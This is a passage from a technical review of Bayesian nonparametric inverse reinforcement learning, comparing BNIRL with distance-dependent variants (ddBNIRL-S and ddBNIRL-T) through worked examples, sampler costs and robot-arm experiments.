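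The rescaling also has a drawback, because it can make a trivial slip count as much as a serious one. If a state has two actions with Q-values of 1.000 and 0.999, the rescaled values are 1 and 0. At β = log 9, the odds are 9 to 1, the same as for Q-values of 1.0 and 0.1. The original softmax rule at β = 10 gives odds of only about 1.01 to 1 for the trivial slip, which seems much more reasonable.

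With rescaling, an irrelevant action can also change the odds between two others. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 1.0 and 0.9, so the odds are again 9 to 1 after rescaling. If a third action would lock the agent in a room and so has a Q-value of 0, the first two have rescaled values of 1 and 0.9. The odds between them fall to about 1.25 to 1, although their Q-values have not changed. Under the original rule, the odds between two actions depend only on their own Q-values. Neither likelihood is clearly better in general, and the choice depends on whether the analyst is more worried about walls or about small differences.

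### Looking beyond the next step

Both rules score an action by what an ideal agent would do afterwards, not by what the demonstrator did. Willibald and Lee (2025), in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, instead divide the value of following the recorded route to a subgoal by the value of the best route. They assume predictable moves and a reward on arrival, so this score is γ raised to the number of extra steps in the recorded route. At γ = 0.99, one wasted step lowers the score only to 0.99, while fifty lower it to 0.61. Multiplying the reward by a constant does not change the score.

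Willibald and Lee turn the scores into probabilities by applying a softmax across the candidate subgoals rather than across the actions. A likelihood should be the probability of an action given the subgoal, but the result is closer to the probability of a subgoal given the action.

Willibald and Lee tested their method on a robot that pushes a box and changes direction along the way. BNIRL put most of the recording into one group, whose subgoal was the final state. Each action in that group was a sensible step towards the final state, even though the whole route was not a sensible way to get there. BNIRL assigned 41.8% of the samples to the correct phase, compared with 89.3% for their method. However, their method also uses contact forces and other measurements, and clustering on those measurements without any subgoals reached 79.5%. Much of the gain may therefore be unrelated to the new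 score.

### Mistakes and new intentions

β largely determines how many subgoals the model finds, whichever likelihood one uses. If a demonstrator heading east takes a step north, the model can treat the step as a mistake or as a move towards another subgoal. A low β makes mistakes probable enough that one subgoal can explain a route with many of them, while a high β makes them so improbable that adding a subgoal is the better explanation.

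The β needed to infer a second subgoal depends on how many actions deviate from the first. Suppose a demonstration has 50 actions, each a choice between two, and there are 50 equally probable candidate subgoals. Most of the actions are the best choice for subgoal A, and the other m are the worst choice for A but the best for subgoal B. With the rescaled likelihood, moving the m deviating actions into their own group multiplies the likelihood by exp(βm). It also multiplies the prior by 1/50 for the extra subgoal and by η(m − 1)!(49 − m)!/49! for the extra group. The second and third columns below give the β at which the gain in likelihood equals the penalty from the prior. The last column gives the β that best fits a demonstrator who has only subgoal A and makes m mistakes.

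| Deviating actions | Threshold at η = 1 | Threshold at η = 0.001 | β fitted to the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

At β = 4 and η = 1, for example, the model would treat one or three deviating actions as mistakes but ten as a second intention. Reducing η a thousandfold has a large effect for one action but a small effect for ten, because η enters once per group and β enters once per action. This may be why Michini, who used η = 0.001 in experiments with a model car, found that the results were not very sensitive to η.

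The CRP ignores order, so the thresholds are the same whether the ten deviating actions are consecutive, which suggests a detour, or scattered, which suggests carelessness. Šošić and colleagues therefore want the prior to account for where and when actions occur.

A third possibility is that the demonstrator planned badly. In an example from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), an agent picks up one key and then goes back for another, which it needs to reach a blue gem. Because the method models an agent with limited planning, it infers that the blue gem is the goal once the agent turns back. BNIRL could treat the two keys as separate subgoals, but it could not represent the first as part of a poor plan for reaching the gem. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) separates such planning errors from slips in execution, in which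 the agent takes a random action with a fixed probability. That probability doesn't depend on Q, so the scale of the reward can't affect it.

### Three turns with a model car

Michini tested the effect of β on a recording of a radio-controlled car making right turns of three different radii. The driver varied the radius on purpose, so the correct number of subgoals was three. For each value of β, Michini ran 50 trials of 1,500 sampling iterations and averaged the number of subgoals.

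Below β = 10 the sampler found one subgoal. Between 10 and 60 the average number of subgoals was within two standard deviations of three, and above 60 it was higher. Michini regards the middle range as fairly wide and offers no analytical method for choosing β. A sixfold range is useful if the analyst already knows roughly where to look. But the two-standard-deviation criterion is lenient, since more variation between trials makes it easier to meet.

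The limits of 10 and 60 also depend on the magnitude of the reward. Doubling it would move them to about 5 and 30, although Michini calls the magnitude "not critical". An analyst with a different car or reward would have to repeat the sweep, and could not tell which part of the range was right without a recording in which the number of subgoals is known.

The test also used a modified likelihood. Because the car's actions are continuous, Michini replaced the sum in the denominator of the softmax rule with a maximum. The best action then scores 1 for every subgoal and every β, while a worse one scores exp(−β × the difference in Q). Where the demonstrator makes mistakes, this reverses the preference for nearby subgoals. In the corridor at β = 1, a step away from the goal scores 0.17 when the goal is ten cells away and 0.48 when it is a hundred cells away, so the same mistake counts less against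 a distant subgoal. The limits from the car test therefore don't apply to the original softmax rule or the rescaled one.

### Measuring a driver's skill

Michini proposes that the same procedure could measure a driver's skill. If the instructor had asked the driver to repeat a single turn, the differences in radius would be errors, and the analyst could raise β until the sampler consistently found more than one subgoal. The value at which this happens, β = 10 in this recording, would be the measure of expertise. Michini also suggests using it as a starting point for interpreting later demonstrations that may have several subgoals.

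The analyst can't work out both the driver's skill and the number of intentions from the recording alone, because each estimate depends on the other. The same turns fit a clumsy driver with one intention and a precise driver with three. Telling the driver to repeat one turn solves this by fixing the number of intentions in advance, and the analyst can then use the measured skill to count the intentions in a different recording. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a related point about people who label data for AI systems, which is that one can't identify their β without a known reward to calibrate it against.

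Even with the instruction, the threshold includes the penalty for adding a subgoal, so it is not an estimate of the driver's β. In the example with 50 actions, the threshold at η = 1 is about twice the β that fits the mistakes, and the gap is wider at η = 0.001. The threshold tends to be higher for drivers who make fewer errors, so it could be used to rank drivers on the same task with the same settings. But using it as β to interpret later demonstrations would overstate the driver's skill and could turn ordinary mistakes into subgoals.

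If the analyst knows what the driver was trying to do, it is simpler to choose the β that makes the recorded actions most probable. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using a separate calibration phase in which people or simulated agents gave feedback five times while pursuing each of four known rewards. In simulations with very noisy feedback, the fitted β produced reward estimates that were much better than those from a default β of 1 and almost as good as those from the true β.

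They also found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. When a person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the posterior can concentrate on the wrong reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports that a slight underestimate is safer, and notes that most Bayesian IRL methods still need someone to set β by hand. Both results concern a single reward. In a subgoal model, an underestimate can also merge separate intentions, as it did with the three turns when β was below 10.

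Another option is to infer β together with the goals. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) estimated a person's reward and expertise from the same behaviour. In simulations, its errors were on average about 100 times smaller than when incorrect values were assumed. But it assumed one reward for each person. If the number of subgoals is also unknown, either a lower β or an additional subgoal can account for the same deviations.

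One explanation of the demonstration with ten deviating actions has a single subgoal and β = 1.4, the value that fits ten mistakes. Another has two subgoals and a β so high that mistakes almost never happen. At η = 1, the first explanation is about 56 times as probable as the second, but at η = 100, the second is about 1.8 times as probable as the first. Inferring β from the demonstration therefore makes the answer depend more heavily on the prior over partitions.

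## Grouping actions by place and time

The CRP groups actions without regard to where or when they happened. Šošić and colleagues argue that this leaves BNIRL with no sensible way to predict what a demonstrator will do in a new state, and that it makes the demonstrator's mistakes look like changes of goal. They replace the CRP with a prior under which actions close together in space or time tend to share a subgoal.

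### Why BNIRL expects the same goal everywhere

Suppose the sampler has found every subgoal and every group correctly, and an analyst wants to predict the action a* in a state s* that the demonstrator never visited. The prediction is an average over the groups:

P(a* | s*, demonstration) = Σ P(a* | s*, gⱼ) × P(z* = j | z), summing over groups j

The first factor depends on s*, because the best move towards a subgoal depends on the starting point. The second factor, the probability that the demonstrator would be pursuing subgoal j, doesn't depend on s*. Nobody has observed an action at s*, so this probability comes from the CRP rule alone, which gives a group with nⱼ of the N actions the probability nⱼ/(N + η).

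For example, a delivery robot might always head for a warehouse when it is in the eastern half of a town and for a depot when it is in the western half. The recording has 60 actions toward the warehouse and 40 toward the depot, and η = 1. BNIRL gives the warehouse a probability of 0.59 and the depot 0.40 on every street in town, even a western street one block from the robot's usual route to the depot.

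Michini and How propose choosing the group that is most probable after summing over all the actions the demonstrator might take in the new state. Each term in the sum is the group's CRP probability times the softmax probability of an action. The softmax probabilities add up to 1, so the sum equals the CRP probability, and the rule selects the largest group, and therefore the same subgoal, in every state.

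The exchangeable prior that Šošić and colleagues blame is a problem here only because BNIRL takes the states as given. If each group also had a probability distribution over locations, a new state in the west would be much more probable under the depot's group, and the model could keep the CRP as its prior. Šošić and colleagues instead make the prior depend on the locations.

Michini and How also suggested following the subgoals as waypoints in their recorded order. Šošić and colleagues object that this uses time and place only after the grouping is finished, when errors in it can no longer be corrected. It also requires a measure of distance between states, which is hard to design when the states aren't physical positions. Finally, it needs a single ordered recording, so it can't handle demonstrations by several people that don't line up, or a set of state-action pairs without times.

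### Why a slip looks like a new goal

Suppose a robot takes 30 steps towards an eastern goal and then 20 towards a northern one, but on the tenth step it slips and goes north. A northward move has probability 0.1 under the eastern goal and 0.9 under the northern one. When BNIRL's sampler reassigns the slip, the eastern group has 29 other members and the northern group has 20, so the weights are 29 × 0.1 = 2.9 and 20 × 0.9 = 18. Leaving new groups aside, the slip joins the northern group with probability 0.86, even though the robot went east for the nine steps before it and the 20 after it.

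One misassigned action has little effect on the estimated subgoals. But anyone reading the assignments in order would conclude that the robot switched subgoals at step 10 and switched back at step 11. The likelihood can't correct this because it scores each state-action pair separately. Šošić and colleagues compare BNIRL to a "bag of words" model, which treats a document as a collection of words in no particular order.

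### The distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process

Blei and Frazier (2011), in *Distance Dependent Chinese Restaurant Processes*, describe a prior that links items to each other instead of assigning them to groups. Every item i chooses one link, either to another item or to itself:

P(i links to j) ∝ f(dᵢⱼ) if j is another item

P(i links to i) ∝ ν

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance from i to j. The score function f never increases with distance and is zero at infinite distance. The self-link weight ν acts roughly like η in the CRP. Two items belong to the same group if a chain of links connects them, regardless of the links' direction. Many sets of links can therefore produce the same grouping, and links can form cycles.

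Each link depends only on the distances, not on the other links. The 2023 review *Advances in Bayesian random partition models* gives time differences and spatial distances as typical choices. Blei and Frazier consider three score functions: a window that is 1 up to some distance and 0 beyond it, an exponential decay, and a logistic curve that is a smooth version of the window.

If three state-action pairs are recorded at times 1, 2 and 10, with f = exp(−distance) and ν = 1, then the pair at time 2 has weight 1 for a self-link, exp(−1) = 0.37 for a link to the first pair and exp(−8) = 0.0003 for a link to the last. Dividing these weights by their total gives the middle row of the table.

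| Pair recorded at | Links to time 1 | Links to time 2 | Links to time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| time 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.0001 |
| time 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.0002 |
| time 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.9995 |

The first two pairs share a group if either links to the other, which happens with probability 1 − 0.73² = 0.47. The last two share a group with probability less than 0.001. Under a CRP with η = 1, both probabilities would be one half.

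The CRP is a special case of the ddCRP in which items can link only to earlier items and every such link has weight 1. An arriving item then has n ways to join a group of size n, so its weight for that group is n. Its weight for starting a new group is ν, which takes the place of η.

Outside this special case, unobserved items can affect the grouping. Suppose there are pairs at times 1 and 3 only, with the same score function and self-link weight as before. They share a group with probability 0.22. Adding a pair at time 2 raises this to 0.30, even before we observe what the demonstrator did then, because the new pair can link the other two. Blei and Frazier prove that, apart from variants built from separate CRPs, the CRP is the only ddCRP without this property. The prior over groupings of a demonstration therefore depends on the recording's sampling rate. Keeping only every tenth sample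 changes which groupings are probable, unless the analyst adjusts the score function to match.

Every group contains exactly one self-link or one closed circle of links, so counting these gives the number of groups. With 100 pairs recorded one time unit apart, f = exp(−distance) and ν = 1, the expected number is about 50, compared with 5.2 for a CRP at η = 1. Doubling the length of the recording roughly doubles it, whereas under the CRP the number grows only logarithmically. Even lowering ν to 0.01 leaves more than 15 groups, because neighbours often link to each other, forming a closed circle. A slower decay reduces the number further. With f = exp(−distance/10) and ν = 1, it is below 10. Šošić and colleagues recommend matching the scale of the score function to the duration of the task, and judging by these figures, this choice seems to matter at least as much as ν.

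Blei and Frazier tested the ddCRP on text. On a month of *New York Times* articles, it predicted the last three days better than the CRP at almost all the settings they tried. On 12 years of papers from a machine-learning conference, it did better than the CRP with a logistic score and a two-year scale. So a prior that uses time can help a good deal, but someone has to find a suitable time scale.

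### ddBNIRL-S: one subgoal for each state

Šošić and colleagues built two models on this prior. ddBNIRL-S groups the states of the MDP, so every action that the demonstrator takes in a given state serves the same subgoal. Each state links to another state with a probability that falls with distance. An unvisited street in the west of the town will therefore probably end up in the same group as the visited streets around it, and the model predicts that the robot will head for the depot from there. A CRP over states would also give each state a single subgoal, but unvisited states would join groups according to group size instead of distance.

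(Šošić and colleagues print the link rule for states with an equals sign, but the weights must be divided by their total, as in the rule for ddBNIRL-T.)

The distance from state i to state j is the expected number of steps an agent needs to get from i to j under the best policy for reaching j. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall may be next to each other on the map but 30 steps apart by this measure. This is appropriate because an agent heading for the same goal would often leave them in different directions. The distance from i to j can also differ from the distance from j to i. On a one-way street, for example, the next house may be one step away, while returning to the previous one requires a trip around the block. One can calculate these distances by giving the agent a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives, which makes its expected total reward the negative of the distance.

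Šošić and colleagues say that the policies needed to compute travel-time distances are already available, because the algorithm computes them for the likelihood. This holds only if every state is a candidate subgoal. If the analyst restricts the candidates to visited states, as Michini and How did, the algorithm still needs a policy for reaching each unvisited state, because states can link to those too. On the 400-cell grid with 75 visited states, it would have to solve more than 75 planning problems. Using travel-time distances therefore undoes much of the reduction in computation that made BNIRL attractive for large maps, unless the analyst approximates the distances or computes only the short ones.

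A score that falls to zero creates another difficulty. It assumes that the demonstrator approaches each subgoal from one part of the map, although people may drive to the same supermarket from home and from work. Šošić and colleagues add a constant to the score:

f(Δ) = (1 − κ) × f̄(Δ) + κ

where Δ is the distance, f̄ is a score that falls towards zero, and κ is greater than 0 and at most 1. Distant states can then link directly, so that two regions can share a subgoal without everything in between joining them.

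κ has to be very small on a large map. In the middle of an open 20 by 20 grid with eight reliable moves, f̄ = exp(−Δ) and ν = 1, the local part of the score adds up to about 7 over all the other cells. At κ = 0.01 the constant adds up to about 4, so nearly a third of the links go to a cell chosen at random. On a grid ten times as wide, the constant adds up to 400 and almost all the links are random, which brings back the problem that distance was meant to solve.

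A later model by some of the same researchers shows why connecting nearby states matters. *Correlation Priors for Reinforcement Learning* (Alt, Šošić and Koeppl, 2019) gave each state its own subgoal instead of using groups, but made the subgoal probabilities of nearby states similar. On a map with walls, this reproduced a demonstrator's policy visibly better than treating the states as unrelated. Without the correlation, the demonstrations provided no information about subgoals in unvisited states, so the model averaged over every possible location and tended to send the agent to the middle of the map.

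### ddBNIRL-T: one subgoal for each recorded action

ddBNIRL-T groups the recorded state-action pairs, as BNIRL does, but the distance between two pairs is the time between them. The prior therefore favours demonstrators who pursue a goal for a while before turning to another. The method needs a time for each pair, which any continuous recording provides.

The constant κ also helps when a robot on its way to the north room breaks off to recharge and then continues north. Without κ, the two northward stretches may be too far apart in time to link, and the model would then have to use three groups for two goals. Two of those groups could have the same subgoal, but the model would penalize the extra group and would not treat the two stretches as one intention.

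Šošić and colleagues call ddBNIRL-T a strict generalization of BNIRL, apart from its rescaled likelihood. This needs a small qualification, because recovering the CRP requires changing the distance as well as the score. Pairs must link only to earlier pairs, but the time difference in ddBNIRL-T is the same in both directions.

A hidden Markov model can also make goals persist, using a probability of switching from each goal to each other goal. ddBNIRL-T has no such probabilities to estimate, but this also means it can't learn that a visit to the dock usually follows a visit to the west room.

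### Choosing between them

The choice depends on whether the demonstrator follows a fixed policy. If the reward and transition probabilities stay the same, the demonstrator knows its environment, and the state includes everything that influences its decisions, then some optimal policy depends only on the state. ddBNIRL-S can represent any such policy, in the extreme case by giving every state its own subgoal. When a demonstrator takes different actions in the same state, ddBNIRL-S has to treat some of them as mistakes. BNIRL could assign them to different goals, which would be an error if the demonstrator follows a fixed policy.

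ddBNIRL-T is appropriate when the demonstrator's goals change, or when they depend on something that the state leaves out. A taxi driver's turns at a junction depend on the passenger's destination. An observer who doesn't know the destination will see the driver go left in the morning and right in the afternoon, and will need a model in which the goal can differ between visits. If the observer does know the destination, it can become part of the state, and ddBNIRL-S will work again.

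Modelling the robot in the hall requires ddBNIRL-T, because the robot leaves the middle cell in four directions and ddBNIRL-S allows only one subgoal there. ddBNIRL-S is enough for the loop around a ring, because a demonstrator who always goes the same way round takes a consistent direction at every point. The loop is not optimal for any single reward that depends only on position, but ddBNIRL-S can explain it by dividing the ring into arcs and placing each arc's subgoal at the start of the next arc.

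ddBNIRL-S includes all the states from the beginning, so the same posterior samples provide predictions for any state, including unvisited ones. ddBNIRL-T provides a policy for each phase of the recording, so predicting an action also requires deciding which phase the demonstrator is in. Blei and Frazier point out that adding an item that earlier items could link to also changes the posterior for those earlier items, so the sampler has to run again. In ddBNIRL-T, this happens whenever the recording gets longer.

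### A sampler that sums over subgoals

BNIRL's sampler alternates between groups and subgoals. Šošić and colleagues sample only the links and sum over the subgoals. For a group C, the likelihood of its actions is

L(C) = Σ P(g) × ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, g), summing over candidate subgoals g and multiplying over the actions in C

To update a link, the sampler first removes it. If it was the only connection between two parts of a group, the group splits. The sampler then chooses a new link from i to j with probability proportional to

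- ν, if the item links to itself
- f(dᵢⱼ), if i and j are already in the same group
- f(dᵢⱼ) × L(A ∪ B) / (L(A) × L(B)), if the link would merge groups A and B

The ratio in the last line measures how much better one subgoal explains the two groups than two separate subgoals do. Suppose there are two equally probable goals, one on the right and one on the left, and each move has probability 0.9 under the goal it leads towards and 0.1 under the other. A group of two rightward moves has likelihood (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41. Merging two such groups gives four rightward moves with likelihood (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴)/2 = 0.328, so the ratio is 0.328/0.41² = 1.95. Merging two rightward moves with two leftward ones gives a ratio of 0.0081/0.41² = 0.048.

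If the sampler's only options are a self-link with weight 1 and a link at distance 1 with weight exp(−1), the second option has a prior probability of 0.27. Conditioning on the actions raises this to 0.42 when the groups agree and lowers it to 0.02 when they don't.

Unlike the evidence against merging, the evidence for it has an upper limit. With two equally probable candidate goals, the ratio for groups that agree cannot exceed 2, however long they are, because merging only removes one factor of the subgoal's prior probability. With 50 such candidates, the limit is 50. For groups that disagree, such as ten rightward and ten leftward moves, the ratio can be as low as about one in a billion.

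The robot that slipped on its tenth step shows how the new prior changes the result. Suppose the score is exp(−distance/5), ν = 0.1, each step takes one unit of time, and no other action currently links to the slip. Merging the slip with the 29 eastward moves has a ratio of 0.2, and merging it with the 20 northward moves has a ratio of 1.8. But the eastward moves are much closer in time, so their scores add up to 8.2, compared with 0.08 for the northward moves. The slip joins the eastern group with probability 0.87, joins the northern group with probability 0.08, and stays alone with probability 0.05. Under the CRP, it joined the northern group with probability 0.86. If the decay is half as fast and ν = 1, the eastern group's probability falls to 0.48 and the northern group's rises to 0.35.

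Because L(C) averages over all the candidates, opening a new group no longer depends on one random draw, and when many subgoals explain a group equally well, they all count toward L(C). The analyst can still recover the subgoals afterwards, because for any sampled grouping, the posterior probability of subgoal g in group C is proportional to its term in the sum for L(C). Willibald and Lee's later method went back to sampling the subgoals, along with the number of groups and the assignments.

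Because moving one link can move a whole block of actions, the sampler explores different groupings more quickly. Blei and Frazier compared their link sampler with a standard one that moves items individually, with settings that give both the same posterior. In 100 runs of each on articles from *Science* and the *New York Times*, the standard sampler got stuck much more often, especially on *Science*. The standard sampler already summed over the group parameters, so the comparison isolates the effect of the links. Because the data were documents, it doesn't show how large the effect would be for subgoals.

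The sampler can also work without recorded actions if the data include the state that followed each visited state. It then treats each action as another unknown and samples it in proportion to the probability that the action would have led to the next state, multiplied by how well the action fits the subgoals that explain the rest of its group. For example, a robot that moved one cell east probably chose to go east, but it may have chosen northeast and missed. Sampling the actions requires the transition function T, which BNIRL already needs for planning.

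### The cost of the links

Planning comes first, with one MDP to solve for each candidate subgoal, as in BNIRL. Šošić and colleagues then bound the work for one sweep through all the links. If there are G candidate subgoals, D recorded pairs, K groups and M links, it is proportional to

G × D × K × M

M equals D for ddBNIRL-T and the total number of states for ddBNIRL-S. If there can be as many groups as recorded pairs, D replaces K in the formula.

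With 75 recorded pairs, 75 candidate subgoals and three groups, a sweep of ddBNIRL-T takes up to about 1.3 million operations, and a sweep of ddBNIRL-S on a 400-cell grid takes up to 6.8 million. A BNIRL sweep takes only about 6,000, because it scores each action under the current subgoals and then scores each candidate once against its group's actions. However, the new models may need fewer sweeps.

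The bound is pessimistic because removing a link often doesn't split a group. An implementation can also store the likelihood of each group's actions under each candidate subgoal. To evaluate a merger, it multiplies two stored numbers for each candidate instead of using the individual actions again, which reduces the maximum for ddBNIRL-T to about 0.4 million. For ddBNIRL-S, the larger problem is that M grows with the map even if the demonstration stays the same length.

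### The three-subgoal demonstration again

Šošić and colleagues tried both new models on the data from Michini and How's first test, which had three subgoals and a wall. Both found three groups, with smoother boundaries than BNIRL's. BNIRL had put some neighbouring actions in different groups although they were part of the same leg of the trip.

The new models give each group of actions a posterior distribution over subgoals. For the group that goes around the right-hand end of the wall, the distribution covers a wide area above the wall, because a goal anywhere in that area would explain the route. It ends abruptly on the left, since a demonstrator with a goal in the upper left would more likely have gone around the other end. The distribution is less precise than the single cells that BNIRL found, but it better describes what can be inferred about the goal from the route without assuming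 that the demonstrator reached it.

ddBNIRL-T produced three policies, one for each phase of the trip, and ddBNIRL-S combined much the same three policies into a single map, with each one applying in its own region. The example therefore can't show which model is better, since either can describe this demonstrator. It is also weak evidence of an improvement over BNIRL. Šošić and colleagues present the groupings as pictures without a measure of error, and each picture for the new models comes from one sample, drawn with a procedure that favours the most probable groupings. How much the groupings vary from sample to sample remains unclear.

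## Predicting new actions, and tests on a robot arm

Šošić and colleagues built ddBNIRL mainly to predict what a demonstrator would do in states the recording does not cover. The predictions of ddBNIRL-S depend on where the demonstrator is, unlike BNIRL's.

### Averaging over partitions and subgoals

To predict the action a* in a state s*, Šošić and colleagues average over N partitions drawn by the sampler:

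P(a* | s*, demonstration) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ Σ P(g | Cₙ) × P(a* | s*, g), summing over samples n and candidate subgoals g

Cₙ is the group that contains s* in sample n, and P(g | Cₙ) is the posterior probability of subgoal g given the actions recorded in that group. The last factor can be the softmax rule, which predicts what a fallible demonstrator would do, or a rule that always picks the best action for g, which gives the move the demonstrator should make. An exact average would cover every possible set of links. A 400-cell grid has 400⁴⁰⁰ of these, about 10¹⁰⁴¹, so sampling is the only practical option.

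Suppose the sampler has drawn ten partitions for the delivery robot's town and s* is an unvisited western street. In seven samples, the street is in the same group as the trips to the depot. The subgoal posterior for that group has probability 0.9 on places best reached by going west and 0.1 on places to the north. In two samples, the street belongs to the warehouse group, whose subgoals are all to the east. In the last sample, its group contains no recorded actions, so the posterior is the same as the prior, which here favours each of the four directions equally. With the best action for each subgoal, the probability of going west is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.655. East gets 0.225, north 0.095 and south 0.025.

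The calculation averages over possible rewards, which can give a different prediction from using only the most probable one. For example, if a group's subgoal is a northern cell with probability 0.4 and either of two eastern cells with probability 0.3 each, using only the most probable subgoal predicts a move north, but the average predicts a move east with probability 0.6.

But the average predicts the action in one state at a time, so it isn't a plan. A robot that always takes the most probable action may go east in one cell because of one set of possible goals and north in the next because of another. Its path as a whole may not make sense for any single goal, and the robot isn't guaranteed to reach one.

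### What following waypoints requires

The alternative is to keep one location for each subgoal and visit them in the recorded order. In the thesis, Michini turns each subgoal into an option, which can start within a distance ε of any recorded state in the subgoal's group, follows the optimal policy for the subgoal, and stops within ε of it. Michini used such options to drive a model car, and flew a quadrotor using inferred subgoals as waypoints.

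Like any use of waypoints, this requires a measure of distance between states, the times of the recorded actions, and recordings that can be aligned. If one person visits the rooms in the order east, north, west and another visits them in reverse, there is no common order to follow.

The demonstrator also has to reach each subgoal, or at least come close to it, because the subgoals are ordered by when the demonstrator arrives at them. An analyst can ensure this by allowing only visited states as subgoals, but the explanation may then need more subgoals than the demonstrator had. For example, if two people walk towards the same station from different sides and both recordings stop short of it, a model limited to visited states needs a subgoal at the end of each path, while a model that can place subgoals anywhere can explain both paths with one subgoal at the station.

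The waypoint method makes no prediction in a state farther than ε from every recorded state, because no option can start there. ddBNIRL-S makes a prediction in every state, though the prediction may be very uncertain. But waypoints preserve the order of the errands, so a robot following them can leave the middle of the hall in a different direction on each visit. ddBNIRL-S can't represent this behavior.

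### Random decision problems

To test prediction, Šošić and colleagues generated random MDPs with 100 states and 10 actions. For each state and action, they drew transition probabilities that tend to concentrate on very few next states. An agent that repeats an action in the same state has about an even chance of ending up in the same next state both times. The states have no positions on a map, so travel time is the only natural distance between them.

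In each problem, some randomly chosen states had rewards between 0 and 1 and the rest had none. The discount factor was 0.9. The demonstrator took the best action with probability 0.9 and a random worse one otherwise, so only about a third of its trajectories of length 10 would contain no mistakes. The learning methods received the states in order but not the actions, so BNIRL and ddBNIRL-S had to infer the actions too.

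The measure of error was the value loss, which is the root-mean-square difference between the learned policy's value and the optimal value across the 100 states, divided by the root-mean-square optimal value. A loss of 0 means the learned policy is as good as the optimal one everywhere, and a loss of 1 means it collects no reward from any starting state. This is a much better test than the policy loss of Michini and How, because it covers states outside the demonstration and doesn't penalize a different action that is equally good.

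Three of the methods use subgoals:

| | BNIRL | BNIRL-EXT | ddBNIRL-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items grouped | recorded actions | recorded actions | all states |
| Prior over partitions | CRP | CRP | ddCRP |
| Action likelihood | softmax | softmax | rescaled softmax |
| Subgoal in a new state | depends on group sizes | same as for the nearest recorded action | averaged over samples |

Šošić and colleagues devised BNIRL-EXT for this test because the waypoint method doesn't apply to separate trajectories with no common order. BNIRL-EXT runs BNIRL as usual and only then uses travel-time distances to assign each state to a subgoal.

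The other three methods were maximum-margin IRL (the method by Abbeel and Ng that Michini and How had also tested), maximum-entropy IRL, and direct policy learning. For direct policy learning, Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning*, infer the probability of each action in each state without a reward or planning. They argue that this suits tasks such as fault detection, where the behaviour may be too far from optimal for any simple reward to explain it.

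Over 100 runs, the subgoal methods clearly did best when few states had rewards, even with very little data. When many states had rewards, BNIRL and BNIRL-EXT became much worse, but ddBNIRL-S still had a lower loss than the other methods. A likely reason is that BNIRL predicts the same subgoal in every state. This does little harm when only one or two states have rewards, because the same subgoal is then right almost everywhere, but with many rewarded states the best subgoal varies from state to state.

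BNIRL-EXT differs from BNIRL only in using location to choose a subgoal in a new state, so comparing the two isolates the benefit of doing so. Šošić and colleagues attribute the further difference in performance between BNIRL-EXT and ddBNIRL-S to using location during inference rather than after it. But as the table shows, ddBNIRL-S also groups different items, uses a different likelihood, and averages over samples, any of which could contribute to the difference. Testing ddBNIRL-S with the original softmax rule would have separated the effect of the likelihood from that of the grouping.

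With dense rewards, ddBNIRL-S predicted the demonstrator's behaviour well, even though a demonstrator with rewards scattered over many states is not heading for a series of single targets. This is impressive as prediction, but it shows that good predictions prove little about the subgoals. With enough groups, ddBNIRL-S can imitate any fixed policy, and the subgoals are then only a convenient way to encode actions.

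The problems also suited ddBNIRL-S because every demonstrator had a fixed reward, so a fixed policy was the right kind of model. The single-reward methods had the same advantage, which makes ddBNIRL-S's win over them more convincing. But BNIRL can give one state several subgoals, which could only hurt it here.

### Hand-guided motions

To test on real data, Šošić and colleagues recorded motions of a lightweight robot arm made by KUKA. A person guided the arm by hand while sensors measured its seven joints. The analysis used only the position of the arm's end in a horizontal plane, reduced from 50 measurements per second to 5. The researchers assigned each position to a grid cell and each movement to the closest of eight compass directions.

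The transition model came from the earlier grid-world tests and was not based on the arm's mechanics. Šošić and colleagues chose it partly for simplicity and partly to show that the method tolerates modelling errors. The mismatch makes the test harder, but reducing the problem to a small grid makes it easier by removing most of the difficulty of modelling a seven-jointed arm.

In the "Cycle" task, the person moved the arm past a series of marked targets and back to the start. This is a physical version of the loop on which single-reward methods fail. The four recordings used a grid of 18 by 24 cells, each 2 cm wide, for a total of 432 states. ddBNIRL-S divided the cells into regions that matched the stages of the task, and its most probable actions led smoothly around the loop.

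No recording passed through the middle of the loop, so the predictions there had little to support them. A map of the most probable actions hides this, because it shows an arrow in every cell regardless of how probable the action is. Šošić and colleagues therefore also mapped the entropy of the prediction:

H(s*) = −Σ P(a* | s*, demonstration) × log P(a* | s*, demonstration), summing over actions

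The paper omits the minus sign from the entropy formula here but includes it later, for active learning. Entropy is 0 if one action is certain. Its maximum with eight actions is log 8, or 2.08, reached when all are equally probable. For the western street in the earlier example, entropy is 0.93, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four directions.

The regions in the picture of the task came from a sampler that the researchers had adjusted to favour the most probable groupings. This adjustment would make the model look too certain, so they calculated the entropy with a second sampler that didn't have it. The resulting map shows where to distrust the policy, but it doesn't reveal errors in the model's assumptions. For example, if the person's next move depended on which targets the arm had already passed, ddBNIRL-S could predict the wrong move with high confidence.

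### Eight labelled recordings

ddBNIRL-T faced a harder set of tasks. The eight recordings included simple paths that never crossed themselves, paths with a few crossings, and long drawings such as a flower with many overlapping strokes. One version of the flower had strokes of the same speed and another had strokes of alternating speeds. The grid cells were 1 cm wide, and both ddBNIRL-T and BNIRL could place subgoals only in visited cells.

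Šošić and colleagues divided each recording into segments by hand and took the end of each segment as its true subgoal. For every moment in the recording, they measured the distance between the true subgoal and the one the model assigned to the action, then took the median of these distances. For ddBNIRL-T, the median was usually about the width of a cell, and on average it was more than 70% lower than for BNIRL.

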